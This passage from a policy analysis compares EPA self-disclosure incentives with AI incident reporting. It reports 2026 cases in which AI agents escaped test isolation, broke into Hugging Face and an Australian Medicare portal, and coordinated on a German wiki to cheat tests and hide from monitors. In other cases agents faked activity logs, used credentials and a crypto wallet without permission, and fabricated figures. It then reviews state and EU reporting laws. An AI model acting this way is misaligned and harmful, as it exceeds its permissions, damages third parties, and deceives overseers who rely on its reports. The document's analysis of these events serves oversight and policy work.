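where R is the cost of confessing, including the repair, F is the cost if regulators find the violation first, and s is the chance that they will. Suppose the repair costs $30,000 and the fine would be $100,000. If EPA waives the entire fine, confessing costs $30,000 and getting caught costs $130,000. With a 2 percent chance of getting caught, the expected cost of silence is only $2,600, so the company says nothing. It would need to expect at least a 23 percent chance before confessing became cheaper. When inspections are rare enough, even a complete waiver gives the company too little reason to come forward, because it still has to pay for the repair.

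Inspections are rare. Stafford's 2007 study covers about 631,000 sites that fall under hazardous waste rules. Regulators inspected 3 percent of them in 2001 and had not visited almost 90 percent in the previous five years. Only 325 sites, about one in 2,000, disclosed a violation in 2001, while inspectors found violations at roughly a third of the sites they visited. Inspectors tend to choose sites they suspect, so violations were probably less common elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that so few sites had anything to report.

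Stafford estimated that a typical site was about twice as likely to disclose a violation if regulators had inspected it in the past five years. Toffel and Short cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, that also linked disclosure to more inspections and enforcement actions. These results fit the model, but regulators may also inspect the sites with the most violations, which have more to disclose. Stafford could not separate the two explanations because nobody has data on violations that companies never disclosed and inspectors never found.

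*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reports a contrary result. It compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that did not use it and were caught. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, which suggests that agencies can do relatively little to encourage self-reporting. However, the comparison group leaves out companies that regulators rarely visit and never catch. Stafford's study compares self-reporting companies with those companies, so it is a better test of whether the risk of getting caught matters.

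On balance, the evidence suggests that penalty relief works better where companies expect inspections, though it doesn't prove that the inspections cause the confessions.

### Whether companies that confess clean up

Toffel and Short tested whether disclosure is a sign that a company has started policing itself. They studied 19,986 facilities that fall under the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They matched each of the 688 with facilities that had not disclosed any but were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. They followed both groups for up to five years.

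After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and tank ruptures, than expected based on the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year for facilities that had averaged 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17 percent less often. Both declines came from facilities with clean recent records, where releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent. Facilities with recent violations showed no significant change in either. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reports that companies that disclosed also complied better with regulations.

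The matching makes this the most careful disclosure study, but it cannot show that the policy caused the improvement. A facility that had just hired a better environmental manager might both disclose more and spill less. The data on releases also come from the companies themselves.

In a 2007 study, Stafford found a much larger reward for disclosure. Sites that disclosed violations in 2001 were, on average, about four-fifths less likely to be inspected in 2002. Sites with poor records gained the most. A typical one had a 15 percent chance of an inspection if it did not disclose and almost none if it did. If that is right, a company could disclose a paperwork violation and then commit a worse one while regulators were less likely to inspect it.

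The reward may not be so large. Stafford isolated the effect of disclosure by assuming that state laws waiving penalties for self-reported violations affect whether a site discloses but not whether regulators inspect it. Her 2007 data were consistent with this assumption, but her 2005 study had found more inspections in states with such laws. Some EPA staff also told Toffel and Short that disclosure made them more suspicious of a company, and a former EPA attorney called it a "red flag". Stafford's estimate covers a waste program and Toffel and Short's covers an air program, so both could be partly right. But Toffel and Short's smaller estimate seems more reliable, and it implies that companies with poor records have little to gain from using disclosure as a red herring.

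### State privilege and immunity laws

Many states offer companies more protection than EPA does. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, counted 22 states with immunity laws in the early 2000s, 20 of which also had a privilege. Another four had only a privilege, and 19 had adopted limited penalty relief modeled on EPA's.

An audit privilege keeps a company's audit report out of administrative and civil proceedings, and in some states out of criminal ones. Like the privilege for hospital reports, it doesn't cover information in other documents that the law requires. A company typically loses the privilege if it fails to correct the violation diligently.

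State immunity laws waive penalties for violations that companies report, usually on easier terms than EPA's. EPA expects access to the documents and employees it needs to investigate the violation and related problems. Most states with these laws require cooperation only on the reported violation and set no specific deadlines for disclosure and correction.

Companies wanted these laws because prosecutors can use a thorough audit to find everything the company did wrong. Environmental groups replied that the laws let polluters escape punishment. Guerrero and Innes tested both claims using reported toxic air emissions from 93 industries in all 50 states between 1989 and 2003. Stafford had earlier studied violations that inspectors found at about 9,500 large hazardous waste sites from 1992 to 2001.

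The table combines these results with the disclosure results from Stafford's 2007 study. The violation figures are percentage-point changes for a typical site, which had an 18 percent chance of a violation under the federal policy alone.

| State law | Disclosures | Chance of a violation | Toxic air emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege | No significant effect | 3 points lower | 8.1 to 15.7 percent lower |
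| Immunity | More likely | 1 point higher | 4.5 to 11.7 percent higher |
| Limited penalty relief | More likely | 4 points lower | Lower, but not significantly in every model |

In the first two rows, privilege was associated with less pollution but no more disclosure, while immunity was associated with more of both. Guerrero and Innes suggest that privilege makes it safer for a company to audit itself, so it finds and fixes more problems, which it can do without telling the regulator. Complete immunity also encourages audits, but it removes so much of the penalty that companies have less reason to prevent violations.

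This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Neither study measured how many companies conducted audits. Guerrero and Innes controlled for lasting differences between states, but states chose which laws to pass, and something else may have changed at about the same time. Their emissions data also come from companies' own reports, so a law that led companies to find and report more of their pollution could make pollution appear to increase. In Stafford's data, the one-point increase in violations under immunity is too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

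The federal policy seems to have had less effect than the state laws. Stafford found no statistically significant change in violations in most parts of the country after EPA introduced the policy. She suggests that privilege may explain the difference, since many states granted it and EPA did not.

Stafford estimated in 2007 that state immunity laws roughly doubled a typical site's small chance of disclosing a violation, about the same increase as she found for sites inspected in the past five years. Among the roughly 35,000 sites that produced the most hazardous waste, the link with past inspections remained, but the effect of immunity was no longer statistically significant, which may be partly due to the smaller sample. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that legal protection can replace inspections.

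### A conditional safe harbor for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, without leaving a gap in liability. The protection would depend on whether auditors follow established best practices.

The AI recommendation sets a condition for the auditors, whereas EPA's policy sets conditions for the company that broke the rules, which has to report the violation, correct it and prevent another. The recommendation could make people more willing to look for problems, much as an audit privilege might, but a developer that finds an exposed credential would still need a separate reason to tell a regulator.

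Outside audits could give developers that reason by making it more likely that someone else will find the problem. The proposal would give independent auditors extensive access to nonpublic information, including staff interviews and governance records, and a serious incident could trigger a new review. A developer that expects auditors to discover the credential has more to gain by reporting it first.

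That depends on how much the auditors can find out. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Developers may also pay the auditors who examine them, so the proposal calls for research into other ways to fund audits and for rules against shopping for a favorable auditor.

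## What OpenAI disclosed in 2026 without special legal protection

In 2026, OpenAI began publishing accounts of AI agents that had escaped its control. It had no assurance of leniency, whereas a polluter that reports its own violations under EPA's Audit Policy knows roughly how much of the penalty the agency will waive. OpenAI still disclosed a good deal, but often months after the event, and in one case only after outsiders had discovered the incident.

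### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, without some of the safeguards that its public products have. OpenAI intended the AI agents running on these models to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages on an internal system and reached the internet. To look for answers to the test, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to *Deviant Machines*, about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

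OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline. The agents found Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and broke in over the next few days. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to the test. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and its investigators made the connection the next day. On July 21, OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

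The July announcement left many questions open. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report after completing its review, but gave no date. OpenAI published the report on August 26, five weeks after the announcement, along with the blog post that contains the timeline.

The August post is candid. It gives causes, such as training that had rewarded agents for cheating. It says that an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. OpenAI also admits that it was not running its best monitoring on these tests. Its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

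Some of this is useful to other developers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that could not solve a task kept trying riskier things. Another company could teach its agents to stop and say that a task seems impossible, as OpenAI is now doing. The same details would help a plaintiff show that OpenAI had been careless.

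Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. The company invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate on terms it set. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers had a few days in OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly one week of activity. Their review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week.

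### The German wiki

The August post did not mention that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website. DseWiki, a site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents then used it for about two months to swap advice on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests and hide from human monitors. Counts of their posts range from about 15,000 to 18,000. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup page.

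Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published these findings on September 4, and Reuters reported the episode the same day. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

OpenAI did not say when it learned about the wiki. The researchers noticed that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site, and took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

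Unnamed employees gave Reuters a more damaging account. Nolan reports that they said they had known about the wiki for weeks, but that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, though The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the denial as a statement that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Neither version of the denial addresses the allegation about executives.

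OpenAI explained that it had seen the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said the episode was similar to others it had already shared, and that neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases. The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, was handled under the usual procedure for a security incident.

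The distinction has some merit, since anyone could edit the site and the agents apparently stole nothing from it. But they filled someone else's website with thousands of posts and worked around the moderators who tried to stop them. Engineers elsewhere would have wanted to know that the message board at OpenAI was not an isolated case.

### A voluntary reporting framework

On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment. The company admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" without one (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

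Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI publishes the case within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI publishes it within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** Publication takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve other organizations.

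The cases most likely to end in a lawsuit will therefore tend to go on the slowest track. Some of that delay is justified, because publishing a flaw in another organization's system before it can be fixed would help attackers. But OpenAI also says that legal obligations can delay the release of details, and the public cannot easily tell which reason explains a delay. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The framework is voluntary, so the company can still decide not to disclose a case.

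OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In one, a model in training wrote notes on 27 occasions telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. In another, a model looking for financial data used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find the data, and made up the figures. Forlini judged that none of the six seemed as serious as the Hugging Face breach. Similarly, companies mostly disclosed minor violations in the early years of EPA's Audit Policy.

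The later cases were more serious. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16. OpenAI rated two of the four newest as critical. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In a less severe case, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

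These reports include unflattering details. The agents questioned whether their actions were ethical and then went ahead, and the automated grader that scored the hospital data task did not consistently treat the behavior as a problem. But OpenAI did not name the government website, so readers could not tell whose data the agent took.

The 19 published cases are also only a selection. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told the California attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is too large for the published list to be a reliable measure of how often these incidents happen.

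### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into a government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, after failing to get data from another Australian agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10.

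OpenAI reported the breach by emailing an address the agency uses to collect cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, so the government was responsible for some of the delay too.

The parts of the email that Information Age quotes are informative but not very candid. They describe a "security vulnerability" in the portal, list what the model had reached, and report no evidence that it had accessed personal information. They omit why the agent broke in and what OpenAI had done wrong. Officials were not confident they understood the agent's actions until OpenAI briefed them on September 22, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

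Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He dated the breach to July 18, but the documents released to parliament and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) both date it to June.

### Why the disclosures were late

A company may disclose an incident late because it hasn't noticed it, doesn't think it worth reporting, or knows it matters and keeps quiet anyway. Legal protection can directly change only the last of these, because it doesn't help a company detect incidents or help employees recognize which ones to report.

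| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI disclosed it | Likely cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early use of the internal message board | From May 12 | Late May, by one team | August 26, in detail | Noticed, but not recognized as serious |
| Hugging Face breach | From July 10 | July 19 to 20 | July 21 | Not noticed |
| German wiki | About two months, including June | Unclear; weeks before September 4, according to staff | September 5, after press reports | Disputed: not thought reportable, or withheld |
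| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, to the agency | Not noticed for up to 54 days; at least 29 more days unexplained |
| Four cases published in October | June | August or September for three of them | Mid-October | Mostly not noticed; the rest unexplained |

Much of the delay that can be explained arose because OpenAI didn't notice the incidents. It was not monitoring many of these tests closely enough to catch the agents, and it found the Medicare breach only when it went back through old records. OpenAI can publish soon after an incident if it notices the problem quickly. For example, an automated grader tried to file fraudulent reports on October 6, and OpenAI had published the case by October 16.

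The events of late May are the clearest example of employees noticing something without recognizing its importance. OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some early signals. It has written clearer rules on when employees must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. These rules address the problem more directly than a legal privilege would.

The wiki is the incident OpenAI most likely kept quiet on purpose. If the employees' account is right, executives knew about it and wanted it kept quiet. OpenAI said it did not consider the episode separately reportable, but this is harder to accept because, after the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that OpenAI refused to answer. The company did report the wiki to the European Commission, which would not say when the report arrived.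 If OpenAI sent the report before September 4, it must have thought the episode worth reporting to a regulator while it was still saying nothing to the public.

Even then, fear of lawsuits may not have been the reason. Fifteen states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, so its lawyers had reason to be cautious. But the company was also dealing with bad publicity and releasing a new model, Astra, which its own researchers had warned was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A law that made the wiki disclosure inadmissible would not have reduced the bad publicity.

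OpenAI's 29-day wait before emailing Australia is harder to explain. The company may have been checking what the agent did, or working through a long list of affected organizations. On September 5, it said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected "in less significant ways". It may also have been putting off an unpleasant message. The documents released in Australia do not show why it waited.

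These categories can overlap. Fear of liability may discourage a company from looking for incidents or encourage it to define them narrowly, as may have happened in some hospitals. This fear didn't stop OpenAI from searching billions of past runs, although the search came after a breach had already made the company's problems public.

The risk of getting caught may matter as much as the law. Stafford's model of polluters predicts that a company will confess when it expects someone to find the violation anyway. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach within a day or so of discovering it, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was likely to look for the source. It kept quiet about a nearly abandoned wiki that few people were watching. The Medicare breach fits the model less well, because OpenAI reported it to Australian agencies, which had not detected it. But by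 September 10, the Nightingale Collective had shown that outsiders could trace the company's agents.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's framework relies on employees to flag cases, so it matters whether they feel safe doing so. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In an open letter on October 8, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information.

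OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

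Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, whose researchers the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

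The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. A company can legitimately keep secrets even from an evaluator it has invited in, and it can also use a confidentiality policy to punish someone for being too open. The researchers worried more generally that the way OpenAI talked about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, fewer employees will flag cases, whatever the reason for the firings.

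None of the five kinds of legal protection would address that fear by itself, because these researchers' dispute was with their employer. The hospital reporting law's ban on retaliation comes closer, but under a similar rule people could still dispute whether an employee had shared the right information with the right people.

### What candor has cost so far

Demands, lawsuits and a government inquiry have followed OpenAI's disclosures, although it is difficult to tell how much the disclosures caused them and how much the incidents themselves did. Hugging Face made the first demand. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement, chief executive Clement Delangue said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defenses. He also asked OpenAI to release the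 details of the attack for others to study.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on September 29, seeking a court order to stop it from knowingly accessing other organizations' computers without authorization. LASST objects to OpenAI's decisions to disable its agents' cybersecurity guardrails and give them tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had described its reduced safeguards and the unsolved tasks a month earlier, so LASST may well have drawn on OpenAI's own account.

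LASST also argues that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The company's admission about the warning signs in late May could support this argument, though OpenAI can reply that the leaders responsible did not understand those signs. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit without merit.

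California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16. Stanciuc reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. The state seeks a court order, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. In its complaint, it cites more than 80 losses of control, a figure OpenAI had given the attorney general's office, and notes that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems.

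This is the clearest example so far of an American authority using what OpenAI told it against the company. A use restriction might have prevented this if the law covered both state attorneys general and information that a company supplies during an investigation. OpenAI may not have volunteered the figure, since it was already under subpoena by September. Bonta's office was also dissatisfied with OpenAI's response to the subpoena, which, according to the complaint, was mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

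The suit suggests that staying silent can also expose a company to legal claims. The state alleges in part that OpenAI misled people, and Bonta accused it of a "lack of transparency". Regularly publishing candid reports might help a company defend itself against that charge, though legal protection for those reports would not. OpenAI has already used its disclosures this way. In *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026), a spokesperson responds to the suit by citing the company's "extensive and transparent effort" to understand misaligned behavior since July.

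The spokesperson also said that California had singled OpenAI out for a problem that other major AI companies share. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in July that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). *Deviant Machines* describes one Anthropic case in which a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. If OpenAI is right that the state treated it differently, disclosing an incident doesn't automatically lead the state to sue. The scale of the Hugging Face attack probably mattered more than the disclosure.

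OpenAI would have faced some of these consequences even if it had said nothing. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and outside researchers uncovered the wiki without the company's help. The Medicare breach is different because the Australian government learned about it from OpenAI. The government's inquiry will examine why Australia's security agencies missed the intrusion and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A lawyer could reasonably cite the possibility of charges as a reason to keep quiet next time. But Albanese's criticism was partly about how long OpenAI waited and how it delivered the news, so a faster, fuller notice would have given him less to criticize.

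## What AI incident reporting laws require and protect

California already had an AI incident reporting law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a state official concluded that the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws require developers to report some incidents but give them little protection in return.

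### Which incidents count

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its reporting section had not changed by May, according to the copy of the state code on Counsel Stack, a legal research service.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. She signed the final version, which aligned some key definitions with California's, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Hugging Face announced its breach ten days later.

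All three laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report any "critical safety incident", which the laws define in the same way, as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
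- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

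These thresholds are high. If a thief copies the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer does not have to report it under the first category unless someone gets hurt. California's law is not entirely consistent about this, because its whistleblower chapter also counts a theft of weights that causes property damage. Only the deception category can cover a near miss. The developer in the earlier example, whose agent used an exposed credential to enter another company's network, would usually not have to file a report.

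### Deadlines, contents and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or having good reason to believe so | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it happened |
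| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First summary of reports due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in any of these states must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalties apply only to large ones, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

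The report can be very short. The states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. None of the laws requires the developer to report the cause, earlier warnings or its own mistakes, so it could report that its agent entered someone else's system without saying that this happened because it had left a credential exposed.

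New York may eventually require more information after a critical safety incident, because its new office can write rules that add to what developers must report. California's emergency office has no comparable power.

### Confidentiality but no protection in court

The three state laws give incident reports only one of the five kinds of legal protection, confidentiality. Each law exempts the reports from the state's public records law. In California, legislators and the governor may see them, but CalMatters (2025) notes that their copies may contain redactions.

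None of the laws makes a report inadmissible or privileged, and none stops the state from using a report to punish the company that filed it. Each also preserves existing legal rights and remedies. An injured company that can't get the report from the state can therefore demand the developer's copy in discovery and, in most cases, show it to a jury as the developer's own statement. The New York and Illinois laws create no private right to sue over a missing report, but a plaintiff can still sue for negligence and use a report as evidence.

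The requirement to explain why an incident qualifies increases this exposure. To report a deception, a developer has to tell the state in writing that the model deceived the developer and that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This gives the developer's lawyers a strong incentive to conclude that the incident did not qualify.

Who receives the reports also matters. In aviation, NASA collects incident reports because it has no power to punish the people who file them. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the state attorney general, and California's emergency office may pass them to other state agencies and the federal government.

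One clause in New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, though a defendant could make that argument without the clause. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe the governor's aim as dampening "the sting of liability", but the clause does not keep the report itself out of court. It may even encourage developers to write reports that emphasize other people's mistakes.

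All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception offers some protection to a developer whose early account of an incident turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't help a developer whose accurate account is embarrassing.

Employees get stronger protection than their employers. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. New York's act has no such section. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. These sections would have done little for the OpenAI researcher who said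 the company fired him over how he had communicated with METR, though another law may have protected him.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the states' shared definition to the breach soon after OpenAI announced it, when only California's law was in force. The paper ruled out three of the four categories because nobody had been killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, has three elements.

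One required element is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, since they got around their restrictions and tried to finish the test with stolen answers. But the agents could also have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR's review in late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes this element easier to prove.

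The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but it measured how well they could exploit security flaws in a closed environment. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, said the models were told to hack but "not told to leave the building". Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguably met. If every evaluation counted as an exception, the law would not cover most of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026.

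The hardest element to satisfy is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. But one could reasonably argue that the element was satisfied, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, and hundreds of them worked together. The law doesn't specify how much the risk has to increase or how a developer should measure it.

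At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, including the evidence of faked logs, about two weeks later. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

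Arnold and Llerena see the law's main flaw as this requirement's reliance on facts that a developer often can't know until someone has investigated the incident, such as whether it involved deception or showed a greater risk. They argue that reporting should produce this information instead of depending on it. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and of other events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures.

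Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it, but since the breach they have called for a stronger SB 53.

### No count of reports yet

California has not yet published a count of the incident reports it has received. Its first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's register of official reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The summary will combine incidents and leave out names, so readers may learn how many there were but not which companies reported them.

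Developers may well have filed no incident reports under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no developer had a critical safety incident, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that some ignored the law.

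### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine these providers a year later.

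Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed does. According to The Next Web, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. The code also calls for a root cause analysis, so it comes much closer than the state laws to requiring a candid report.

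The Hugging Face breach fits these rules better than California's because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators connected the attack to their own test, so a report would have been due by about July 25. OpenAI could still argue that the breach was not serious enough, or that the duty does not cover the unreleased model involved. The released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be harder to exclude.

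The German wiki incident is harder to classify. The Next Web concludes that it fits none of the code's categories cleanly, because the agents caused no security breach and no measurable harm. Thousands of unwanted posts might count as damage to the site owner's property, but calling that damage serious would be a stretch. The date of OpenAI's report to the Commission isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met the 15-day limit, or whether it thought the limit applied.

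Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. They normally have 15 days, but less after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty would probably not have covered an internal hacking test. It was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

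Article 78 requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets. It doesn't stop the Commission from penalizing a provider for something a report reveals, or make the provider's own copy privileged in an American lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) allows European authorities to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, and they consider this useful for US security. A developer's lawyer might notice that the US government could therefore receive a report filed with the EU.

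### Does a duty to report make protection unnecessary?

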